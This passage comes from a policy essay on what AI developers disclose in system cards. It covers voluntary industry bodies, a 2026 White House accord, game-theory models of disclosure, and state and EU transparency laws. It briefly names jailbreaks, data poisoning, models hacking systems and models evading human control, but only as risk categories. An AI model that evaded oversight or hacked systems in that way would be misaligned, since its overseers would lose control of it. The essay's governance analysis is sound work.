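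The brief covers only biology. The Forum calls it preliminary and describes its recommendations as "general rather than absolute", so a member that ignored them would not be breaking any promise.

### What members tell one another

The Forum's members also exchange information that the public does not see. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*.

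- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses and exploitable flaws in a model, such as jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past its safeguards. This category also includes data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from.
- **Threats** concern unauthorized access to models or manipulation of them. Members can share information about who might attack, by what route, and what signs an attack leaves.
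- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and a model's capacity to act autonomously.

The last category covers the same information as the most sensitive part of a system card. The developer in the example could tell its competitors about the biological result through the Forum without telling the public. This would improve safety because the other members could check their own models for the same ability, but customers and journalists comparing products would learn nothing from it.

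The agreement also weakens one of the companies' reasons for secrecy. A developer that shares a finding with its direct competitors can't plausibly withhold it from the public as a trade secret, so its remaining reasons are the risk of misuse and the risk to its reputation. This argument applies only to findings that are shared. The Forum says the agreement facilitates exchange but does not describe a duty to share any particular finding, so members may keep commercially sensitive ones to themselves.

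### Shared tests and scales

Common measurements would make system cards easier to compare, even without a common format. The Forum has supported some work on such measurements through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that its founding members and several philanthropies set up in 2023. One grant supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical problems in virus research that company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can all use. Another grant went to Nemesys Insights for a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.

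If every developer ran the virology test with similar elicitation and published its score, readers could compare models on at least one dangerous subject. The fund can pay for the test, but it does not require anyone to run it or report the result.

In November 2026 the Forum added a scale for scoring the severity of jailbreaks along several dimensions. Without a common scale, one company may call a jailbreak "minor" that another would call "serious", and a company that applies strict standards looks worse than a lenient competitor. A shared scale could reduce this one disadvantage of being candid. But as with the virology test, it can help readers only if companies publish their ratings.

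### No minimum contents for system cards

The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have ever issued a template or a list of minimum contents for system cards. By September 2026 its *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from red-teaming and computing power to the security of AI agents. None is about the contents of system cards, though the biology tiers come closest.

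Such a list would fit the Forum's mandate, which includes identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards. The dispute over elicitation suggests one reason it doesn't exist. The experts could not agree on whether one item in one field belonged in public reports, and a minimum for system cards would need agreement on dozens of items across several fields. The Forum may also have prioritized safety frameworks because its members had promised governments that they would publish them by a fixed date, and they had no similar deadline for deciding what a system card should contain.

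### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and technology executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump compared to a constitution (Singh, 2026, *Trump, tech executives sign ‘morally binding’ AI document*, Reuters). The signatory companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

The accord followed a series of AI security incidents and calls from developers themselves to slow the pace of frontier development. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start". Its four points are, in outline:

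- controls inside the company to monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend;
- staff with enough authority to oversee models and keep them from hacking into technical systems;
- assessment by independent outsiders;
- an independent committee at board level to review internal progress reports on the controls.

As Duball describes them, none of these points requires a company to publish any findings. Monitoring results stay inside the company, and the progress reports go to the board committee. An outside assessor would learn more than the public does now, but the public would benefit only if the company or the assessor chose to publish.

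The 2026 accord calls for less public disclosure than the 2023 White House commitments, which called for a report on every significant new model within their scope. But it calls for more oversight inside the company. Unlike the 2023 commitments, it provides for a board committee, and a director who reads about a dangerous result may be able to delay a release. Under the accord, the developer in the example would find it harder to ignore the biological result but could still keep it from the public as easily as before.

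A case in the news on the day of the signing shows the difference between oversight by a board and disclosure to the public. The New York Times reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before a breach at Hugging Face, for which OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit. A board committee of the kind the accord describes might have heard those concerns earlier, but the public would still have depended on the press to learn of them.

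The accord also states no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models, although the accord relies partly on outside assessment. The agencies he said would pursue bad actors included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noted, not the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC polices deceptive claims by businesses, so it would be a natural agency to act if a signatory misled the public about keeping its promises.

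Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign the White House accord. Nvidia and xAI signed it but had no seat on the Forum's board in its latest annual report. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are in both groups. A disclosure minimum adopted by just one group would therefore leave out large American companies, and neither group includes the Chinese developers that signed the Seoul commitments.

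### The deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some on December 3, when they met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published the dates that evening. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee that reviews its compliance.

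The roadmap is the only item on this list that a company must announce, and it covers future controls, not test results. The minimum standards are internal, so the six companies could each write a different minimum and all meet the deadline. It is also unclear what the standards must cover. According to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a summary of Semafor's reporting by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the "key areas" that the controls are supposed to monitor are not yet fully defined.

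The Forum announced a technical committee on December 4, the day after the meeting. Such a committee would be well suited to combining the companies' separate internal standards into one, at least for the four companies that belong to both groups. It could also draft minimum contents for system cards, but the accord does not call for this.

### What "independent" means

The main criticism of the accord is that it calls for independent assessment without defining "independent". In an opinion article for Fortune, Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, called this a giant loophole (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). A company could hire a firm that depends on it for other business, limit what the firm may examine, and still report that it had met its commitment.

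Desai has a commercial interest here, because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance services and a definition that required accreditation would bring firms like it more work. The criticism is still sound, and the December deadlines did not resolve it. They require each company to hire an auditor by the end of the month but, as Stan points out, set no date for the auditor to finish.

Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers and practitioners proposed a definition that the signatories could have used. Their open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), would bar evaluators from being owned by frontier companies, having other significant business with them, or accepting payment that depends on the findings. It also calls for evaluators to be open about their methods and findings. For system cards, this openness matters as much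 as independence, because if an independent auditor reports only to the board, the public has nothing to compare with the company's own account.

### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also working on a new body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set safety standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the companies are proceeding without government oversight and hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

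The obvious American precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for brokers. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. It can do this effectively because federal law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't go on selling securities to the public.

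An AI body without government backing could copy FINRA's rulebook and inspections, but expulsion would harm a developer much less than it harms a brokerage firm. An expelled developer could keep selling its models, perhaps with some damage to its reputation. Members would also know that competitors outside the body did not have to follow its rules, the same situation that puts candid companies at a disadvantage now.

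To set a minimum of disclosure, the founders would have to decide which findings members must publish, who checks them and what happens to a member that leaves something out. They would also need to attract the other large developers, starting with Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. They could still build a standards body that publishes no findings, if members reported their test results to it in confidence, much as the Forum's members now share findings with one another.

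## The case that companies can set a floor together

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted the government to join their planned Standards Authority. The White House drafted an executive order to set up a joint regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

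Defenders of self-regulation think AI companies can agree on a minimum of disclosure themselves. They argue that developers understand the technology better than legislators, can write rules faster, and are few enough to reach an agreement. They also expect each company to be less exposed to criticism once all of them report.

### Speed, expertise and small numbers

When the White House announced its first commitments in July 2023, the Center for Data Innovation (2023), a technology policy think tank, welcomed them partly because voluntary commitments "can be created and refined much faster than hard law proposals". BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation programs for American industries, similarly argues in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* that government agencies write rules more slowly than new capabilities appear.

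Disclosure rules for system cards need to change quickly because tests go out of date. A law requiring every developer to publish its score on a particular biology test might stay in force for years after the test stopped being useful, whereas a committee of developers could replace the test in weeks.

Mark Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, gives a more detailed version of the argument in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). Thomas would let an AI body update its test benchmarks the way FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, makes minor rule changes. Those changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the public then has 60 days to comment and the Securities and Exchange Commission has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes often take a few months.

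The companies have not yet shown this speed. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, still has no list of minimum contents for system cards. Companies can revise a rule quickly once they have one, but they may take a long time to agree on the first version.

The argument from expertise is stronger. Thomas points out that much of the information needed to judge a model's risks is either proprietary or in the heads of the people who built it, and that government pay scales make it hard to hire those people. Thomas would have the companies lend research and safety staff to the committees that write audit rules. Someone who has tested a model for biological weapons risks knows which details a reader needs to interpret the score and which would help an attacker. They also know which details would embarrass the company, so expertise alone doesn't guarantee a demanding list of disclosures.

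The number of companies is also small. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, whereas Thomas expects an AI equivalent to have perhaps a dozen members. A dozen companies can negotiate a list in one room, and each can read all the others' system cards.

Defenders can also point out that OpenAI released its GPT-4 card before it had promised the government any such report, and that competitors took up the practice, sometimes publishing much longer cards. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, use the examples of aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary industry bodies can improve safety. But a long card isn't necessarily candid, and even if some companies follow the practice closely, others can still publish very little.

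### Londoño's case for industry-led rules

Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute is one of the accord's more sympathetic critics. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he calls it "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered.

Londoño's earlier articles use the government's actions in the summer of 2026 to explain the appeal of industry-led rules. In June the White House issued an executive order that set up voluntary evaluations of frontier models and explicitly disclaimed any licensing system. After Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the administration invoked export controls to stop foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the restriction so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. Fable returned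 weeks later with tighter guardrails. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) complains that outsiders didn't know what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. He expects any system of official pre-approval to suffer from political favoritism, legal uncertainty and capture by the companies it regulates.

In August the White House decided not to publish its updated framework for testing frontier models. Londoño (2026) objects in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the purpose of evaluating models is to build trust, and that the public can't trust an evaluation without knowing the criteria, the evaluators or the results. He accepts that officials must keep some details from attackers, but thinks "specific, targeted restrictions" would be enough.

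This is one of the best arguments for a disclosure floor, though Londoño directed it at the government. It applies equally to a company that keeps its auditor's findings private, which the accord allows.

In his July article, he asks Congress to establish a regime in law rather than leave everything to the companies. He wants it to set clear limits on officials' power and allow enough flexibility for industry-led development.

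### What the companies' leaders want

The plan for a Standards Authority grew out of a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. Developers would voluntarily share models with an industry-funded body up to 30 days before release. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, the body would also popularize best practices for model cards.

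Hassabis said the other leading developers agreed at a high level. "This is where the industry needs to go," he told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported endorsements from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman. Sam Altman of OpenAI also praised the idea.

These leaders agreed that common standards were needed but not on who should enforce them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their positions. Hassabis wanted federal oversight of the new body, with voluntary reviews that could later become a condition of selling a model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opened, and Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States. None of the three proposed that companies police themselves indefinitely. After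 the executive order stalled, only the version without government oversight remained.

The Standards Authority could still help with system cards. According to 李, it would set standards for testing and incident reports, certify auditors, and spell out how developers should fulfill their earlier voluntary commitments. If it gave the companies a common interpretation of what is "responsible" to disclose under the 2023 White House commitments, it would turn an existing promise into something close to a floor. But Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies have not specified what enforcement powers it would have.

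### Why a company might disclose bad news anyway

Economists have a still more optimistic argument, in which companies disclose bad results without any agreement. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) both describe a seller who knows a product's quality and buyers who don't. The seller may stay silent but can't lie, for instance because buyers can check any claim. Disclosure costs nothing, and buyers know that the seller has the information.

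In an invented example, ten labs have each tested a model for how well it refuses to help with biological weapons. Each lab has a different score, from 1 (the worst) to 10.

1. If all ten labs stay silent, customers assume that each model has the average score, 5.5. The labs that scored 6 to 10 would look better if they published, so they do.
2. Customers now know that the silent labs scored between 1 and 5, with an average of 3. The labs with 4 and 5 publish.
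3. The average among the silent labs falls to 2, so the lab with 3 publishes.
4. Two labs remain, with an average of 1.5. The lab with 2 publishes, and customers can work out that the last one scored 1.

Economists call this process unraveling. If it worked perfectly for AI, labs would face no penalty for candor, because customers would think as badly of a lab that published nothing as of one that published the worst score. The penalty exists partly because readers don't reason this way. For example, a journalist may treat a worrying result as unique to one model without asking why its competitors reported nothing.

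Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) showed that unraveling also stops partway if disclosure has a cost, such as giving useful information to competitors. Suppose that publishing costs each lab 2 points. Labs with high scores still publish, but unraveling stops once the only silent labs are those that scored 1 to 5. Customers rate each silent lab at their average, 3. A lab that scored 5 would also end up with 3 if it published, so it has no reason to. For a frontier developer, the costs include legal and security review as well as the loss of trade secrets. A penalty for candor is worse than the cost in Verrecchia's model because it falls mostly on companies with bad news, rather than equally on every company that discloses.

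### When nobody knows whether a lab ran the test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped a different assumption, that investors know whether a firm's manager has any information to disclose. In his model, a manager with bad news can therefore pass for one with no news.

The effect appears when the invented example includes ten more labs that never ran the test and whose models would score 5.5 on average. Publishing is again free. The tested labs that scored 5 or above publish, but the four that scored 1 to 4 stay silent. Customers can't tell those four from the ten untested labs, so they rate all 14 at about 4.6. The lab that scored 1 gains a great deal, and the untested labs lose a little.

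Dye's model fits AI better than Grossman and Milgrom's original theory does, because a result missing from a system card may mean a bad score or no test. In Dye's model, chance determines whether the manager has information, but an AI developer decides which tests to run. If it expects a bad result, it can skip the test and truthfully say that it has nothing to report. It could also get a reassuring score by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities during the test, which undermines Grossman and Milgrom's assumption that buyers can check what a seller discloses.

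A floor could fix part of this without requiring labs to publish scores. If every lab had to state truthfully whether it had run each test on a common list, customers could separate the four labs with bad results from the ten that had never run the tests, and unraveling would resume among the tested labs. But customers would still rate an untested lab at 5.5, higher than a lab that had tested its model and published a 4. So the floor would also have to require the tests, or labs would have a reason to avoid them.

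### Three labs and one agreement

Unraveling depends on what customers infer from a company's silence. An agreement could work even if they infer nothing, because it changes what each company can expect from its competitors. An article on international AI governance in Fortune (2026) describes unilateral restraint as a "strategic liability" in a competitive market. Disclosure could similarly be a liability for a company that does it alone, yet be worthwhile for all of them if they do it together.

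In another invented example, three labs have each found a similar dangerous ability in their models. A lab that discloses its finding gains 5 points in trust from customers and officials. Bad press brings a total penalty of 12 points, split equally among the labs that disclose. A lab that hides its finding gets 0.

| Labs that disclose | Trust earned by each | Penalty for each | Net result for each |
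|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 12 | −7 |
| Two | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Three | 5 | 4 | +1 |

No lab would disclose first, because it would lose 7. Two labs disclosing together would still lose 1 each. If all three disclose, though, each gains 1, and a lab that broke the agreement would get 0 instead. The agreement therefore holds without fines or a regulator, as long as each lab is confident that the others will keep to it. Game theorists call this an assurance game. This argument is the strongest form of the claim that companies won't be singled out once everyone reports.

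The result changes if hiding is profitable. Suppose a lab that hides while the other two disclose gains 3, because bad press drives some of their customers to it. It would gain only 1 by disclosing, so it hides. The other two are left with −1 each, and either would do better to hide as well. The last lab would then lose 7 by disclosing alone, so it hides too and the floor collapses.

A sanction above 2 would restore it, because a lone hider would then end up with less than the 1 it would get from disclosing. That is much less than the 12 in bad press, because the sanction has to cancel only the advantage of hiding over disclosing. It could come from outside the courts. The other labs might publicly expel the hider from their standards body, or large customers might refuse to buy from it. But someone has to notice the hiding, and if a lab that hides a finding has only a 50% chance of being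 caught, the sanction must exceed 4.

The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that voluntary self-regulation needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. In the example, this is true only when a company gains more by hiding information than by disclosing it. Defenders and critics of voluntary agreements disagree partly about how often that happens.

The example depends on two other assumptions that favor the defenders. One is that the press has a fixed amount of criticism to give out. If each lab attracted a penalty of 12 regardless of what the others did, all three would lose 7 by disclosing, and an agreement wouldn't help them. The other is that everyone joins, since a floor that only two of the three labs join leaves both worse off than no floor. Membership is already a problem for the Standards Authority. Its planners don't expect to include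 Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, according to 李, although they could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough.

Anthropic distinguishes between what a company can do alone and what it can do only if others join in. When it dropped an earlier guarantee about releasing new models, it explained, as quoted by Thomas, that it had not felt "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were racing ahead. The February 2026 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, separates measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do from measures it recommends for the whole industry. Regular public reports on risk are in the first group. So at least one developer considers a good deal of disclosure worthwhile without an agreement, while treating some more burdensome safeguards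 as the whole industry's responsibility. That is an encouraging sign about the burden of disclosure, but a floor would mainly have to bring in companies that are less willing.

### Whether a floor would become a ceiling

A common worry about minimum standards is that companies treat them as a maximum. A company's lawyers can advise it to publish only what is on the agreed list. A company that published more would again be doing so alone, and in the three-lab example it would lose 7 on any extra finding. The companies would also write the list themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, makes a related complaint about the accord, which lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

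Even a modest floor would make a developer that now publishes very little disclose more, but a company that already publishes a very long card might cut some of it. Readers could gain if they learned the same basic facts about every model, but they could also lose the most informative disclosures, which are often ones that no list of requirements anticipated. The companies could reduce that risk by revising the list for each generation of models and by requiring developers to report any serious finding it does not cover.

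There is a little evidence that a list of minimum disclosures need not become the most that companies publish. The 2023 White House commitments specified what a report should include, and the longest system cards came afterward. But that list was vague, so companies could hardly have used it as an exact limit, whereas a precise floor would be easier to use that way.

Defenders can also reply that voluntary rules may lead to stronger ones. The accord's signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI counts the White House's voluntary commitments among the existing building blocks. Companies can therefore use a voluntary promise as a starting point for law, though they can also use it as a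 reason to wait. A floor with a review date would make it harder for them to leave a weak list in place.

### Whether competition law allows it

Antitrust law limits what competing companies can agree on. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat price-fixing between rivals as illegal in almost every case. Thomas argues that frontier developers need a legal exception before they can coordinate on safety without antitrust risk. FINRA can coordinate rival brokers because Congress wrote its structure into law.

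Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but he disputes "who writes them" and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these developers, so both sides have an interest in who writes the guardrails.

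An agreement to publish test results is much safer legally than an agreement on prices or on slowing development. It doesn't limit what the companies can sell, and it gives customers more information to compare products. US courts usually weigh the benefits of industry standards against their harm to competition instead of condemning them outright. The Forum's members have been exchanging findings about dangerous capabilities under their 2025 agreement, which suggests their lawyers are comfortable with some coordination.

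Agreeing to punish companies that don't disclose would be legally riskier than agreeing on what to disclose. A court would probably see little harm in three large developers agreeing to publish the same items, but the arrangement could look like a group boycott if they also agreed to cut off a competitor that refused, or pressed customers not to buy from it. This is a problem for the case for self-regulation, because a floor needs a sanction exactly when hiding information is profitable. Publicly naming or expelling a member that breaks its promise carries less legal risk than an organized refusal to deal with it, but may be too weak to deter companies.

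Smaller companies might also find the required tests too expensive. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of complying would not keep many competitors out. This is persuasive for companies at the frontier, but less so for a smaller developer if the founders define "frontier" broadly and require elaborate trials with human participants. The founders could answer much of Gomez's objection by limiting the floor to the most capable models and giving smaller developers and outsiders a say in what it contains. That would probably also make the agreement easier to defend in court, but involving more parties would take away some of the speed and ease of agreement that made self-regulation attractive.

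## The case for law or outside checking instead

A voluntary minimum for disclosure needs a penalty when a company can gain by hiding a bad result, but antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to penalize each other. A government can fine a company without that risk, which is one reason some critics of self-regulation want the minimum set by law. Other critics worry more that developers write their own system cards. They think outsiders should check a developer's claims, whatever a system card is required to contain.

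The arguments for a law and for outside checking are separate, though Illinois has combined the two in a law that requires outside audits. Someone could support a legal minimum for disclosure and trust companies to report honestly, or support auditors whom companies hire voluntarily.

### Why a promise might not last

A developer has little to lose by publishing good results. It has much more to lose when the results are bad and a competitor is about to release a similar model, which is also when the public most needs the information. A company in that position can drop or reinterpret a voluntary commitment without breaking any law, and the commitment never applied to companies that didn't sign it. In the invented example of three labs, once hiding became profitable, one lab hiding its finding was enough to make the other two worse off disclosing than hiding.

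Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a version of this argument in an essay for The New York Times in June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei opposed the moratorium and asked for a federal transparency standard that would require frontier developers to publish how they test for severe risks and what they did about the results before releasing a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies, but Amodei warned that their incentive to be open might change as models became more powerful.

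Anthropic had an interest in such a law, because it already published long system cards and would have had to change less than competitors that disclosed less. But that interest is consistent with the argument for a law, since a company that discloses a lot has good reason to want its rivals to do the same and can't make them do it.

California's legislature similarly concluded from the industry's record that reporting had to be mandatory and standardized. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) includes a finding that the major developers had made published safety frameworks a voluntary best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the finding almost word for word. The Daily Herald reported that Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of a third law, in Illinois, compared AI to cars, electricity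 and air travel, which governments had made trustworthy by building safeguards instead of banning them or leaving them alone.

### What three states require

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one, it must publish a "transparency report" by the day of release. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and the company's website and contact information.

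Most of these items would fit in the first two sections of a 2019 model card, and a company has no reason to hide any of them. The more demanding part applies only to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. In California and New York, their reports must also summarize:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that the company carried out under its own safety framework;
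- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- any other steps the company took to follow its framework for that model.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. Under this narrow definition, a developer doesn't have to report on bias, the subject that led to the model card.

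*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the transparency reports required by the two states as identical. The firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists nearly the same contents for reports under the Illinois law. Illinois also requires companies to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make them easier to compare. The laws differ more in their dates, checks and penalties.

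| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly, for large developers |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
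| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose new model gives more help with biological weapons than its last one, counts as a large developer under California's law. It must then publish a summary of its biological assessment and the result. If it makes a materially false or misleading statement about the risk, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, unless the company made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

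The developer may redact the document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must generally describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Under the Seoul commitments, it could have left out the same material without telling anyone.

The law sets a real but low minimum, because it does not say how detailed a summary must be. The developer could publish much the same sentence as under the Seoul commitments, stating that its model had crossed no threshold. Since that summary would not include the score, the company would have nothing to mark as redacted. A court might find the summary misleading if the model had come very close to the threshold.

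### The European code

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by another appropriate method. The *Overview* also says that the European Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models or recall them began a year after the duties did. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, still has to obey the Act.

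The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes the closest thing to a shared template with legal weight, a Model Documentation Form where companies record the information the EU AI Act requires about a model. The form marks who should receive each item: companies that build the model into their own products, national authorities, or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The general public is not among the recipients.

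According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, a separate chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Under this chapter, a provider writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office that describes the model and how the provider assessed and reduced its risks. The provider publishes a summary only "as necessary", according to the legal commentary site LexBlog.

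METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how much work this could involve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based it mainly on the European code. Its imaginary developer always assesses four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. The developer uses state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's capabilities, gives outside evaluators access to versions with minimal safeguards, and generally repeats the full assessment of its most capable model at least every six months. METR warns that the example may not satisfy the code in every respect.

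Europe would require the developer in the example to tell regulators more than California would, though it might require less public disclosure. The developer would have to explain the biological result to the AI Office in some depth, but European customers and journalists might see only a short summary or nothing. Confidential reporting spares a company bad press, but it also leaves customers unable to compare the model with its competitors.

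### Whom the rules miss

The three states' laws reach well beyond their borders because developers release the same models across the country. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers them a de facto national standard. Unlike voluntary commitments, the laws apply to companies whether or not they agree. But they don't cover several kinds of company and model.

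The revenue threshold leaves a gap. A startup could train one of the world's most capable models with investors' money while earning almost nothing. It would have to publish the languages the model supports but not its biological test results. The California and New York provisions on fines also name only large developers, so the startup could not be fined under them even if it published no report.

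A developer that achieves frontier performance with fewer than 10^26 operations has no duties under these laws. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, host or build on somebody else's model have none either. That exemption is sensible for most businesses, although a company that adds tools to a model can change what the model can do.

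Companies don't have to publish reports on models they keep for their own use either. Large developers must send the states regular summaries of any risk assessments of internal use, but the states keep the summaries confidential.

Foreign developers are harder to regulate. New York's law covers models that operate even partly in the state, which could include a Chinese model that a New York company downloads and runs. But the state would struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no American office or assets.

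### How much the laws borrow

Legislators mostly made existing practice a legal duty. All three states accept a system card as the transparency report if it contains the required items, so a company that already publishes a detailed card may have little to add. The frameworks that large developers must now publish cover much of what the Seoul signatories promised, including risk thresholds and the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them. But a company can now be fined for breaking its own framework.

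The European drafters also worked from company practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected passages from developers' public documents that corresponded to the safety measures in the code's third draft. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter's minimum standard "goes far beyond current industry practices". They can both be right if different companies already followed different parts of the code and none followed all of it.

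This borrowing supports both sides. Defenders of self-regulation can argue that the laws would have had little to require if companies hadn't first invented system cards and safety frameworks. Supporters of legislation can reply that voluntary practice produced good models for a rule, but not every developer followed them.

### Whether statutes can keep up

The main objection to a legal minimum is that it will go out of date. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, describes the problem as an evidence dilemma in which governments that act too early may lock in ineffective policies, and those that wait may leave society exposed. The report defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws.

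None of the three states prescribes a particular test, so their laws won't become obsolete when a benchmark does. But this leaves each company's framework to determine what it tests. The laws' fixed 10^26 threshold could become outdated as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power. California's technology department must recommend updates to that definition every year from 2027, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

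Critics also expect companies to do the minimum. The laws give companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. California encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices but doesn't require them to.

The fines are also small. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is far less. A company that stood to lose an important customer might prefer to pay the fine, although a lawsuit by an attorney general would also bring bad publicity. The European Union's AI Act allows much heavier fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

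A state law may not be permanent. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Supporters of a legal minimum therefore want Congress to act, but a federal standard could be weaker than the state laws it replaced.

### Why a company's own report is weak evidence

A supporter of outside checking could accept everything in these laws and still distrust the resulting system cards, because the developer chooses the tests, runs them, decides when to stop, interprets the scores and writes the summary. Even an honest developer may reach the answer it hopes for.

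Before Illinois acted, the law firm Akerman noted that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that a developer followed its own framework. Attorneys general can sue over a false statement, but they first need a reason to suspect one.

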